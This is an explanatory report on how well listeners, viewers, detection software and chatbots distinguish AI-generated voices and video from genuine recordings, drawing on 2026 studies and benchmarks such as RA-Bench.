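In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 native English speakers in the United States to find the synthetic parts of recordings. Each participant heard 20 clips, all longer than ten seconds. Five were genuine, five were fully synthetic, and ten were genuine recordings with some parts replaced by synthetic speech. The researchers added quiet background sounds to all 20 clips to make them more realistic. Participants could replay a clip as often as they liked. They marked anything that sounded artificial, either as a single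 moment or by setting the start and end of a stretch.

To score the marks, the researchers divided each clip into 0.2-second windows and checked whether the listener had marked each one, allowing 0.2 seconds on either side for slow reactions. Listeners correctly left 96.4% of the windows in genuine clips unmarked. They marked only 8.3% of the windows in fully synthetic clips, which the paper describes as below chance. In the mixed clips, they marked 29.3% of the synthetic windows and 11.4% of the genuine ones.

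The scoring counts the windows a listener marks within each clip, so "below chance" doesn't mean that listeners would have done better by tossing a coin for each clip. A 12-second synthetic clip has 60 windows. A listener who flags one odd word gets credit for two or three windows, a score of 3% to 5%, even if that word has convinced them that the whole clip is fake. In a yes-or-no test, the same person would have been right. The 8.3% is more informative when compared with the 3.6% of windows that listeners marked in genuine clips. They marked fully synthetic speech more than twice as often as genuine speech, so they did hear something, though not much.

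The verdicts on whole clips support the same conclusion. Erscoi and Kinnunen classed a clip as genuine if it had no marks, as fully synthetic if the marks covered more than 70% of it, and as partly synthetic otherwise. By this rule, the group was right about four of the five genuine clips and eight of the ten partly synthetic ones, but it judged all five fully synthetic clips to be partly synthetic. The rule makes partly synthetic clips easier to get right than fully synthetic ones, because even slight suspicion puts a clip in the middle category. Still, the participants were overconfident, as their average confidence was 71.5% and the group's verdicts were right for 60% of the clips.

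Participants also rated how mechanical, expressive, understandable, clean and calm each voice sounded. Genuine clips got the best ratings and fully synthetic clips the worst, a large difference of about one and a half standard deviations, with mixed clips in between. Listeners evidently noticed lower quality in synthetic speech that they didn't mark. They marked synthetic windows more than three times as often in mixed clips as in fully synthetic ones. One likely reason is that the mixed clips contained genuine speech for comparison, which a video with the same synthetic narrator throughout doesn't offer.

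The experiment also varied the context. Some participants read that the clips came from a promising new technology, while others read that they came from a malicious actor. The researchers showed pleasant or unpleasant pictures before the clips, and put the words "This originates from a verified source" on a random half of them. None of these variations reliably changed accuracy or the ratings on its own.

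The main weakness is the age of the voices. Five of the six speech generators were open models, including YourTTS from 2022 and the first CosyVoice, which has had at least two successors. The sixth was ElevenLabs, a commercial service. The difference in perceived quality is probably smaller with the best voices of late 2026.

Training has so far done little to help listeners recognize synthetic voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not improve their judgments. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment by Mai and colleagues in which people caught about 73% of the deepfakes, and hearing examples first made only a slight difference. Sun and colleagues also report modest gains from a short course that taught undergraduates to listen for pitch, pauses,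 breaths and similar clues, mainly on recordings the students had been unsure about.

### Long narration

None of these experiments tested anything like a two-hour history video. The longest clip in Barrington and colleagues' collection lasted 53 seconds, and Bhatti and colleagues' clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds. A long narration gives a listener more chances to catch a mistake, which should help. But it is scripted, and the listener may be cooking or half asleep. The 2026 tests of longer speech measured the systems' output, so they show which audible mistakes the systems make but not how many people notice them.

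In one such test, Xiang and colleagues had six systems read passages of about one and a half to three minutes, each in a single pass, and compared an automatic transcript with the text. Their own system got 3.3% of the words wrong in the shorter English passages and 4.9% in the longest. For CosyVoice3, an open model, the rate rose from 7% to 39%. Some of these errors may come from the transcription, but listeners would notice a narrator garbling a third of the script, so makers who use such a model have to give it the text in short pieces.

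Even the newer system supports only about three minutes per pass. At that length, a two-hour script needs at least 40 passes, and someone has to join the results. Generating speech in pieces can cause abrupt changes of speaking rate at the joins and gradual drift in the character of the voice. *SceneTTS-Bench* (2026) checks for both. Tests of single sentences can miss such effects, according to its review of earlier work. A listener can check for drift by comparing half a minute near the beginning of a video with half a minute near the end.

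Not every synthetic voice drifts, though. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) cut long recordings into two-second pieces and measured how closely each matched the intended speaker. In one system, the match hardly changed between the first piece and the last. Even genuine recordings varied in the same tests, tending to get lower automatic quality scores for the opening piece than for later ones.

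### Which signs justify suspicion

The useful signs are those that a human narrator would be unlikely to produce, or would notice and record again.

| Sign | Innocent causes | How much suspicion it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Invented syllables in the narrator's own voice | Few; a damaged file usually gives clicks or gaps | Strong |
| Abbreviations or dates read without understanding, such as "wed first" | A slip that the editor missed | Strong, especially if repeated |
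| One name pronounced in several ways | An unfamiliar name; takes from different days | Moderate |
| Stress on the wrong word | Reading an unfamiliar script; joining two takes | Moderate if frequent, otherwise weak |
| Sudden changes of pace or voice | A new microphone; a cold; a later correction | Weak to moderate |
| Skipped or repeated words | Bad editing | Weak |
| Uniform pacing | Reading from a script; software that shortens pauses | Weak |
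| Missing or regular breaths | Editing; a noise gate, which mutes quiet moments | Very weak |
| No room sound | A recording booth; a close microphone; noise reduction | Very weak |

Even a strong sign that a voice is synthetic is evidence only about the voice, since a channel's owner may write an accurate script and have a clone of their own voice read it.

The absence of all these signs is only weak evidence that a voice is human. A person may have read the script, but the makers may also have used a better system, spelled out the difficult names or generated a bad passage again. In Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners accepted 67% of the real voices as real, but also 39% of the clones. If half of all narrations were synthetic and viewers did as well as those listeners, a voice they judged to be real would be human about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a narration picked at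 random.

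## What visible errors do current generators and AI presenters make?

A hand with six fingers was once the best-known sign of an AI-generated image, but current generators seldom produce one. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* describes an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI-generated image authentic because the hand in it had five fingers. Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the voice-clone experiments, warned that any advice he gave on spotting fakes might be out of date in six months (Ghaedi and Sidibe, 2025, in *Fact check*, the broadcaster DW's guide to fake newscasts).

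Many of the remaining errors occur because a video generator learns what footage usually looks like but typically keeps no separate list of the objects in a scene and doesn't calculate the forces between them. It can therefore produce convincing wood, skin and sunlight but fail to keep the number of cups on a table consistent. *Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts visible errors into 30 types, which include surface flaws (such as odd colours and textures), faults in an object's structure, and breaks in motion, cause or continuity.

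Developers are trying to fix the surface flaws. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the company improved skin, eyes, lighting and colour saturation in its Seedance 2.5 model because AI videos often looked artificial. Glossy skin was never strong evidence of AI generation, since makeup and beauty filters also produce it.

### AI presenters

A presenter at a desk is an easy subject for a generator because the background hardly moves and the hands do little. For this reason, Ghaedi and Sidibe count fake newscasts among the most polished AI videos. The errors in these videos tend to be in the presenter's face.

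A speaker has to close both lips completely to say p, b or m. The closure lasts roughly a tenth of a second, or two to three frames of video. If a lip-sync model smooths the movement between two vowels too much, the lips come close without touching. A viewer can check this by slowing the video down at a word like "problem" or "member".

Sound and lips can also be mismatched in real video, because of dubbing or a badly aligned soundtrack. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) deliberately misaligned a soundtrack by delaying a real presenter's voice by one second. With a delay like this, the lips still close for every p, b and m, but always too early by the same amount. In a poorly generated face, some closures are missing, or the timing is right for one word and wrong for the next.

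Generators make errors with teeth because a portrait with a closed mouth doesn't show them. The model has to invent them, and may do so a little differently each time the mouth opens. Ghaedi and Sidibe advise viewers to look for teeth that are too smooth or shiny, or that change shape mid-sentence. The change in shape is stronger evidence, because dental work can also make real teeth smooth and shiny.

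Some AI presenters repeat the same nod or hand movement regardless of what they are saying, because the avatar service films an actor for a few minutes, reuses that footage and generates only the mouth. Real people have habitual gestures too, but details such as the movement of a sleeve differ each time. A fixed gaze is much weaker evidence, because people reading from a teleprompter also stare into the lens.

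Systems that paste a generated face onto filmed footage have trouble when a hand crosses the face. The software has to work out which is in front, and if it fails, the fingers blur or the mouth shows through them. Wegmann and colleagues made their synthetic presenter by pasting a generated face only 256 pixels wide onto footage. Models that generate the whole picture have no seam between face and footage. The maker can also choose a presenter who keeps both hands on the desk, so the absence of this error is weak evidence that the presenter is real.

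It is uncertain how often the best avatars of late 2026 still make these errors, but their faces are probably good enough for reading the news. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison from November 2026, tested four current generators: Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0. One prompt asked for a man who, within 15 seconds, weeps, discovers that he has won the lottery, sees that the ticket has expired and smiles bitterly. Seedance controlled the facial muscles well throughout. Kling's main fault was that the man's face twisted too violently with joy, but newsreaders seldom need to show such strong emotion.

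Visible flaws make viewers more sceptical of both AI-generated and genuine video. Wegmann and colleagues showed 365 US adults a seven-minute lesson about viruses, either in its original form or with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The flaws in the synthetic versions made the lesson less credible but had little effect on learning. In an earlier experiment, adding a ghosting filter to the genuine video also made it less credible. The experiments date from 2023, and today's synthetic presenters have fewer visible flaws.

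### Generated scenes

Objects vanish, merge or multiply most easily when something passes in front of them. While a ball is hidden behind a person's leg, for example, the model has to recreate it from the surrounding frames. Tang and colleagues show a clip in which two footballs become one and then two again. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *How to Spot AI Fakes (For Now)* mentions an early example, a horse that disappears in the middle of an early 2024 clip made with OpenAI's Sora.

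Newer models still make objects appear or change without cause. Android Authority's *Early look* (2026) describes objects appearing from nowhere in a dinner scene from Google's Gemini Omni in May 2026. In the DoNews test, a pair of glasses gained an extra arm as it flew through the air in Vidu's clip, and a watermelon's flesh turned from white to red in Wan's. Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), 20 raters compared the output of 14 models, looking for objects that vanished, passed through barriers or changed colour, shape or number after something had hidden them.

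Contact and weight go wrong because the model has learned how pushing, biting and falling look, not what causes them. *SemComp-Bench* (2026) has a useful list of things to look for:

- solid objects that pass through or merge into each other
- hands, feet or wheels that lose contact with what they are touching, or have no effect on it
- objects that react before anything touches them
- rigid things that bend, stretch or melt.

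In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a paddle goes through the hull of a boat. *Verus-Insight* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a potter whose fingers merge with the clay, and a plank that rises from the ground and stands upright with nobody near it.

DoNews tested the newest models on three harder tasks. The first was a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging steel balls. Kling got the motion right, and Seedance's was nearly right but too slow. In Vidu's version two balls overlapped, and after five seconds they began flying about. Wan's was wrong from the start. In the second task, no model could properly wind spaghetti onto a fork. Vidu showed the pasta lying loose on the plate, then neatly coiled a moment later when the fork came up. The third task was a lighter moving around a man's face in the dark. In Seedance's clip the shadows moved with the flame, but in Kling's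 the light on the face changed about a second after the lighter had moved under the chin.

DoNews used one prompt per task, so its results show that these errors still occur, but not how often. The prompts were also deliberately difficult. Someone illustrating a story about pensions can ask for an office corridor, which gives the generator few chances to make a visible error.

Journalists' checklists disagree with recent tests most about lettering. GIJN warns that garbled text now rarely reveals that a picture is AI-generated, because image generators can now produce correctly spelled words. That is largely true of still images, but in video the letters also have to stay the same while the camera, the sign or the people in front of it move. Small letters are especially difficult because many generators work on a heavily compressed version of the video. LTX Video, for example, uses a compression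 ratio of 192 to 1, according to Sarfraz and colleagues. A shop name a few pixels high may be lost in the compression, and the model then fills the space with shapes that only resemble letters.

Several evaluations from 2026 found errors in the text shown in otherwise convincing videos. *VTR-Bench* (2026) shows four separate text errors in a single Seedance 2.5 clip, and found that models with similar overall scene scores differed markedly in how well they rendered text. *TextVBench* (2026) includes a separate test of whether letters stay the same throughout a clip. *Enhanced Video Text Editing with Trajectory-Aligned Glyph Rendering* (2026) tested changing the words in existing footage. The best of the video editors used for comparison, a Seedance model, reached a sentence accuracy of about 60%. Text errors also appear in explainers. K-Dense's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) reports 35 trials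 of science videos, in which the labels on a volcano and the physics on a chalkboard behind a presenter were nonsense.

Fake street reports often contain garbled lettering that the maker missed. Ghaedi and Sidibe found a "breaking news" banner that began "Iriay, Tord for the coteat" and a reporter whose microphone bore the name "The INFO Misisery". Microphones, jackets, number plates and shopfronts are more useful to check than captions, because makers usually add captions afterwards with ordinary editing software, which reproduces the text as typed. They can add a correct logo the same way, so a logo does not show that a broadcaster made the video. After an airline crash, dozens of TikTok videos featured AI presenters dressed as CNN or BBC reporters.

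Short shots are a weaker sign of AI video than they used to be. The fake reports from 2025 that Ghaedi and Sidibe describe lasted eight seconds, the limit of the tool that made at least one of them. Standard clips have since grown to 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Seedance 2.5 generates 30 seconds at a time, which can include several camera angles, and lets users extend the result to several minutes. Human editors also cut every few seconds. The end of a long shot is more useful to check, because errors may have built up by then. Vidu's cradle went wrong only after five seconds, and in another Vidu clip an illuminated sign reading "AI Boss" had turned to gibberish by the end.

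### Animated stills

An animated still may begin with a real photograph, so its first frame can be flawless. But a photograph shows a scene from only one position. If the simulated camera moves forward or sideways, the model has to fill in what was behind the people and beyond the photograph's edges, and these areas may change from frame to frame. Windows and kerbs in the background then slide or bend while the people in front stay still.

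A photograph contains little information about what happened next, so a model animating one tends to add small movements that would suit almost any picture, such as hair stirring, smoke rising, or a crowd swaying without anyone going anywhere. If the narration lasts longer than the clip, the maker may repeat the clip or run it backwards, so that a flag, for example, flaps in exactly the same pattern every few seconds.

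Documentary makers have long panned and zoomed across photographs without AI. When they do, nothing in the picture moves relative to anything else. Some editing programs separate the foreground from the background and move them separately, which looks more like AI, but the people in the picture still don't blink or turn their heads.

When a clip is generated from a photograph, the content of the photograph can be a better clue than the motion. GIJN describes a clip presented as footage of an Israeli missile hitting Evin Prison in Iran. Someone had generated it from a photograph taken in 2023, and the shrubs had no leaves although the footage was supposedly from summer. A reverse image search on the first frame of such a clip has a good chance of finding the original photograph, because that frame is the closest to it.

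### How often viewers are right

In an experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, 87 people watched clips without sound and could replay each one as often as they liked. They were right 60% of the time overall, but their accuracy varied widely with how the designers had made the clips.

| Kind of clip | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Image-to-video | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| Outpainting (footage extended beyond its original edges) | 49% |
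| Text-to-video | 43% |

More than half of the text-to-video clips therefore passed as real. The experiment can't show whether animated stills are easy to spot in general, because each technique used a different generator. The text-to-video clips came from Google's Veo 3, the image-to-video clips from LTX Video and the outpainted clips from Wan VACE. LTX Video is designed for speed and can make five seconds of footage in two seconds on a powerful chip, so the 79% may reflect a weaker model rather than the technique. Each technique also had only six clips, and all the AI clips were made with tools from 2025.

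The averages reported by Sarfraz and colleagues don't support their conclusion that viewers have a general bias towards assuming that footage is synthetic. Viewers called 36% of the real clips AI and about 57% of the AI-generated clips AI. There were equal numbers of real and AI-generated clips, so "AI" made up about 47% of all answers, whereas a general bias towards that answer would have put it above half. The bias appears only for real nature scenes, which viewers judged correctly 48% of the time and called AI the other 52%. Viewers should therefore be cautious about judging a natural landscape to be AI-generated because it looks too perfect.

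*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people watching five-second clips, half of them real and half made with a newer generator, Veo 3.1. None of the clips showed an identifiable person. Each viewer described 20 clips, then judged whether another 20 were AI-generated. Viewers were right 66.4% of the time, and did better on physics demonstrations (70.8%) than on scenes in the style of professional stock footage (62.0%).

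Viewers mistook AI clips for real ones in 18.1% of all judgments and real clips for AI in 15.5%. Half the clips were AI, so viewers caught about 64% of the AI clips and wrongly flagged 31% of the real ones. (A caption in the paper swaps the two errors, which would mean viewers caught 69%.) The researchers had given Veo a frame from the matching real video along with a description, so these clips were also made with a form of image-to-video. Viewers caught far fewer of them than the 79% in the earlier experiment. The clips and viewers differed too, but the comparison makes it more likely that the high figure was due to LTX Video and not to image-to-video itself.

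The eye-tracking suggests why people miss visible errors. In one generated clip, a burning stick burst a balloon while a rod on the apparatus nearby became two. People who only had to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for signs of AI spent more time on the rod. In another, an orange ball rolled quickly across the frame while a tennis ball changed from green to brown. Viewers who thought that clip was real had looked mainly at other parts of the picture. The researchers chose these two clips as illustrations, but they fit the wider result that people searching for AI moved their eyes in larger jumps around the generated clips and looked at each point for less time.

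Afterwards, 25 of the participants said they had looked for violations of physics or unstable objects, and 15 said they had relied on a general feeling, such as that everything looked too perfect. Shi and colleagues compared the two groups' eye movements but not their accuracy, so the study can't show which approach works better.

Surveys with more people have found similar or worse results. McGill describes a test in which just over a thousand US adults split about evenly on almost all of eight clips. HarrisX's original report, *Sora AI Videos Easily Confused with Real Footage in Survey Test* (2024), adds that most respondents guessed wrong on five of the eight. Four of the clips were OpenAI's launch demonstrations for the first version of Sora. OpenAI presumably picked its best results for the launch, so the test was harder than it would have been with ordinary Sora clips. The test is also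 dated, as OpenAI had shut Sora down by the spring of 2026, according to 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026). In a later test, also with more than 1,000 people, participants judged 57.1% of clips correctly, as TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality* reports. Runway, which sells realistic AI video and so benefits from a low score, ran that test on its own Gen-4.5 model.

Experts do much better than ordinary viewers. Four of them judged the 500 clips in Tang and colleagues' real-or-AI test and got 93.6% right. Half the clips were in the easiest category, with obvious errors, but the experts still scored 90.1% in the hardest. The experiments used different clips, so the gap between 60% and 90% is only a rough measure of how much expertise helps. Still, it suggests that many generated clips from 2025 contained visible errors that ordinary viewers overlooked.

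### How to look at a suspicious clip

Slowing the video down is the most useful step, because many errors are brief and small. Zhang and colleagues had annotators check 96 AI-generated clips frame by frame, and the annotators marked 326 errors, one to five per clip. Of the 321 errors in the final analysis, 133 lasted a tenth of the clip or less, which is about half a second in a typical five-second clip. A third covered less than 4% of the picture. The researchers favoured clips with subtle errors, so errors in the average generated clip may be easier to spot. On a computer, YouTube can play at a quarter of normal speed, and the comma and full-stop keys move a paused video by one frame.

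On the second viewing, it helps to ignore the main event and check three places where generators still fail. The first is any point of contact, such as a hand on a cup or a foot on a stair. The second is lettering in the scene, which the viewer can compare at the start and end of a shot. The third is each cut. If the shots before and after it are supposed to show the same moment, the number of people, their clothes and the furniture should match.

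| Sign | In late-2026 models | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that vanish, merge or multiply within a shot | Still occurs | Few; a hidden edit or a visual effect |
| Solid things that pass through each other | Still occurs | Few; a visual effect |
| Lettering that changes during a shot | Still common in small or dense text | Compression; motion blur |
| Lips that stay open on p, b and m | Uncertain; probably rarer in the best avatars | Dubbing; a low frame rate |
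| Teeth that change shape | Uncertain | Compression |
| An identical gesture that keeps returning | Likely where a service reuses footage | An editor who reuses a shot |
| A background that bends behind still people | Likely in weaker models | Image stabilisation; a wide-angle lens |
| Skin or scenery that looks too perfect | Fading | Makeup, filters, good weather |
| Only short shots | Fading | Ordinary editing |
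| Extra fingers | Rare | Almost none |

Partnership on AI's *Is this AI slop on your plate this Thanksgiving?* also lists odd cropping as a sign of AI generation, and says a video is likely to be AI-generated if it looks like phone footage but has black borders above and below. That claim is too strong, because people often add the same borders when they repost a genuine video in a different shape.

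Low resolution should make a viewer less confident about whether a clip is real or generated. Blur and compression hide the small errors that would expose a generated clip, and they also smear letters and merge fingers in genuine footage. A low frame rate can be just as misleading. GIJN recalls the case of Claudia Muro, a nanny who spent 29 months in jail after 2003 because a security camera that recorded too few frames made her gentle movements look violent. The footage was real, but nobody had checked how the camera distorted it. If a clip is small and blurred, the viewer should look for a sharper copy, preferably the earliest upload, before judging details such as fingers.

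## How well does detection software work?

Detection software often works well on the collection its developers tested it on and badly on other clips. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RA-Bench, a test built from footage of real crises. One program, ReStraV, averaged only about 56% on RA-Bench, compared with 98.6% on a public collection. Both scores are AUC, the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen AI-generated clip as more likely to be AI than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing would score 50%.

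### What the programs look for

A classifier learns from thousands of labelled clips, some real and some generated, until it can sort them. Nobody specifies which differences it should use, so it may use irrelevant ones. In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated the real and generated clips in one large collection almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.9%) using only the number of frames of each type in the compressed files. This worked because the real clips were much longer than the generated ones and had a different frame rate. A classifier that learns such a shortcut scores very well on that collection but may fail on any generated clip of normal length.

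Shortcuts also cause false alarms. Cakiroglu and colleagues set the thresholds of several detectors so that they flagged 5% of the real clips in the collection they were trained on. Each detector then flagged at least 15% of the real clips in at least one other collection, and in the worst case all of them. Resetting the threshold using real clips from the new collection brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer generated clips.

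Other programs look for traces of the decoder, the part of a video generator that expands its compressed working version into full frames. *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trace. Most decoders produce frames in groups, often of four, and the quality varies slightly with a frame's position in its group. Viewers can't see this, but a program can measure it by passing a stretch of the clip through a similar decoder, noting the error, and repeating the process, starting one frame later each time. If the error dips at every fourth starting frame, the clip has probably been through such a decoder. A camera records each frame separately and leaves no such pattern.

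Sun, Li and colleagues found that the pattern was significantly stronger than in real clips for 30 of the 36 generator versions they compared. It is less reliable for judging a single clip. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, the method caught 34% of the clips from the median generator. The method also works less well when the picture hardly moves, as with an AI presenter at a desk. A generated still that an editor pans across shouldn't have the pattern, because it never went through a video decoder. Real footage acquires the pattern if someone runs it through a video decoder of this kind, so some AI tools for sharpening old film could make genuine footage look generated.

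Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, can describe the errors they find, such as a hand that merges with a cup. Some are general-purpose chatbots, and others have had extra training on real and generated video. A viewer can check a described error by watching the clip again, which isn't possible when a detector gives only a percentage. But newer generators make fewer visible errors, and the errors a model describes may not be what led to its verdict.

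### Reposted and partly edited footage

Compression discards fine detail that viewers won't miss, including many traces of generation. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated reposting through platforms such as TikTok, WhatsApp and X. Within five rounds of compression, the AUC of WaveRep, a detector that relies on fine traces, fell from 93% to nearly 50%, which is no better than chance. A clip in a photo-montage video may already have been compressed several times before the maker uploads it.

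Liu and colleagues then tested 18 detectors on 10,000 clips, most of them AI-made and all compressed in this way. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of real clips, no detector caught more than 15% of the AI-made ones. At their normal settings, one detector flagged every clip as fake, including all the real ones, while another caught fewer than 1% of the fakes. Unfamiliar generators and subjects also lowered the score of Skyra-RL, a multimodal detector, from 74% to 63% on clips that had not been reposted.

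The collection also included real footage that someone had partly altered by replacing a person, changing the lighting or generating a continuation. The continuations were the hardest to detect for both WaveRep and D3, the detector with the best overall AUC. Long videos that mix real and generated clips are also difficult, because many research detectors examine only eight or 16 frames. Eight frames spread evenly over a ten-minute explainer are about 75 seconds apart, so a five-second generated clip can easily fall between them. A program that averages its scores over the whole video can miss the clip too.

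People also did poorly on this material. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of the clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, who together caught 44.5% of the AI-made clips and mistook 33% of the real ones for AI-made. The specialists did no better than the students, unlike the experts in Tang and colleagues' test, who had easier clips to judge.

### RA-Bench

RA-Bench is the most useful test for news because its generated clips start from real events. Liang and colleagues collected 1,830 clips of wars, disasters, accidents, political events and the like. They gave the first frame of each clip and a written description to nine video generators, much as someone would to animate a news photograph. The generators produced 16,056 silent clips of roughly two to eight seconds each.

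Twenty reviewers judged the clips as "real", "generated" or "uncertain" without knowing where they came from, with three reviewers for each clip. Four of the generators were open-source models, which anyone can download, and five were closed models, which companies offer only as a service.

| Source of the clip | Judged generated | Judged real | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 22.8% | 71.9% | 5.3% |
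| All generated clips | 60.3% | 33.9% | 5.8% |
| Open-source generators (average) | 68.6% | 26.3% | 5.0% |
| Closed generators (average) | 52.9% | 40.6% | 6.5% |
| Kling | 45.1% | 47.7% | 7.3% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 51.9% | 7.4% |

The percentages are shares of judgments, not of videos. All 20 reviewers did better on the open-source generators than on the closed ones. Even with Seedance 2.0, they answered "generated" nearly twice as often as they did for real footage, so they could tell some difference. But the reviewers judged an average of about 2,400 generated clips each, far more practice than an ordinary viewer gets. Five reviewers in a row accepted each of 633 generated clips as real, and half of those clips came from Kling or Seedance 2.0.

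Liang and colleagues tested seven traditional detectors, which give a score but no explanation. When set to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, the detectors caught an average of 6.7% of the clips from open-source generators and 4.4% of those from closed ones, about the same as flagging 5% of clips at random.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general-purpose multimodal models, detected just over half of the generated clips and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the real ones. The human reviewers did slightly better on both counts. Some models' results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, labeled 85% of the generated clips as fake when prompted for a plain verdict, but only 5.5% when prompted to diagnose specific aspects of the video first.

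Multimodal models with extra training seemed to work better, but Liang and colleagues found that the results of one of them, Skyra-SFT, depended heavily on clip length. It caught 34% of the clips from the generator Wan2.2 when their lengths varied, and 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. Its detection rate was 49 percentage points higher for clips of exactly five seconds than for others. When the researchers replaced the time labels on the frames with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, that gap shrank to 1.5 points. In the training data, a final time label of exactly five seconds went together with one of the two answers, so the model had probably learned to rely partly on the time labels. Skyra also explains its verdicts in words, but a viewer could not have discovered this reliance from the explanation alone.

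### Clips that start from a real photograph

Liang and colleagues also varied how much real material the generator received. They used Wan2.2 to make three versions of each clip: one from a written description alone, one that also started from a real frame, and one that started and ended on real frames. The table gives the average hit rate of the specially trained multimodal detectors.

| What the generator received | Hit rate |
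|---|---|
| Description only (text-to-video) | 70.5% |
| Description and real first frame | 42.7% |
| Description and real first and last frames | 28.3% |

According to the paper's figures, the same detectors wrongly flagged about 26% of real clips as fake. So with two real frames, they flagged generated clips barely more often than real ones.

This is probably because the photograph supplies the faces, buildings and lettering that the generator would otherwise have to invent, and which a multimodal model checks for errors. The result comes from one generator and three detectors, two of which the researchers ran in two ways. The traditional detectors didn't follow the same pattern and were no use in any of the three cases, averaging an AUC of 33% on text-to-video, 51% with one real frame and 45% with two.

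This matters for news because people who make fake clips have plenty of real photographs to start from, and two pictures of the same event are enough to make the kind that is hardest to detect. Although starting from a real photograph helps a clip get past detection software, it also makes the clip easier to trace with a reverse image search, however good the generator is.

In a further test with 150 of the real events, Liang and colleagues imitated what happens to clips as people share them. They recompressed the clips, halved their width and height, cut them to eight frames per second and added a made-up news badge. The hit rate of the specially trained models fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Eight frames per second is harsher than most reposting, so 1.4% is close to a worst case. But recompression alone lowered the hit rate to 29.9%, and adding the badge to the recompressed clips lowered it to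 14.0%. The models also classified more of the real clips as real when those clips carried the badge, which a false news channel can add to every video for free.

### Voice detectors

Some software for detecting synthetic voices examines the sound itself. In their survey, Sun and colleagues describe detectors that look for traces of the vocoder, the final stage of many text-to-speech systems, which produces the sound wave. Other software checks whether a human mouth and throat could have made the speech. One such detector reconstructs the shape of the speaker's vocal tract and caught over 90% of synthetic voices even in short recordings. Another clue is that in human speech, a consonant slightly changes the pitch of the vowel after it. The text-to-speech systems in one study reproduced this effect in common words but not in rare ones.

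Compression, noise and room echo hide the traces that AI generation leaves in the sound. Playing a voice through a loudspeaker and re-recording it hides them too, because this adds the acoustics of the room and the character of the microphone. Clues from pronunciation are harder to fake, but the software has to match the sound to the words accurately, which is difficult in short or noisy clips. Background music probably harms both methods, since it covers faint sounds and fills the pauses. Some detectors also give pauses too much weight. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) points out that they pick up differences in the length of silences that have nothing to do with how the speech was made.

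Detection software has the most trouble with new AI generators. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) recounts a 2022 study in which detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard test had error rates above 50% on recordings from elsewhere. In a later test on deepfakes that people had circulated in 2024, audio detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, fell by about half. The main error rates that Sun and colleagues report date from 2023 and range from 0.1% to 13.5%, depending on the detector and the collection of recordings. None of these figures measures how well detectors handle AI voices from late 2026.

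Detectors can also fail when a synthetic voice changes, even if it sounds no more human. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence* adjusted one stage of a text-to-speech system, and the detectors made more errors although the measured quality of the speech stayed about the same. Compression can also cause detectors to mistake real voices for fake ones. Some phone and messaging technology can compress speech with a neural codec, which rebuilds the sound with a network like those in speech generators. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that this compression made detectors perform much worse. Those that had come to rely on codec traces were affected most and mislabeled genuine speech as fake more often.

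Listeners sometimes judge voices better than detection software does. Sun and colleagues cite a comparison in which people recognised genuine voices more reliably than several detectors did, and noticed some robotic voices that the software missed.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people ask a chatbot whether a video is real. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested how well this works for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible Sora logo with a free tool, and asked three chatbots two questions about each video: "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Gemini failed to identify the videos as AI in 78% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Grok in 95%. These figures count a refusal to answer as a failure. In at most 13% of the tests, the answer included a statement that the chatbot couldn't detect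 AI content, although OpenAI confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT has no such ability.

With the logo in place, the failure rates were 0% for Gemini, 7.5% for ChatGPT and 30% for Grok, which attributed one video to a non-existent outlet called "Sora News". In *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a test on close-up videos of tapping, cutting and whispering, removing watermarks also lowered multimodal models' scores by about 30 percentage points on average. Much of these models' apparent ability to detect AI-generated video therefore comes from recognising watermarks.

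NewsGuard used no real videos, so its test gives no false alarm rate. RA-Bench provides some data on false alarms. In that test, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the real clips but caught only 3% to 4% of the generated ones, so its answer of "real" is almost no evidence that a clip is real.

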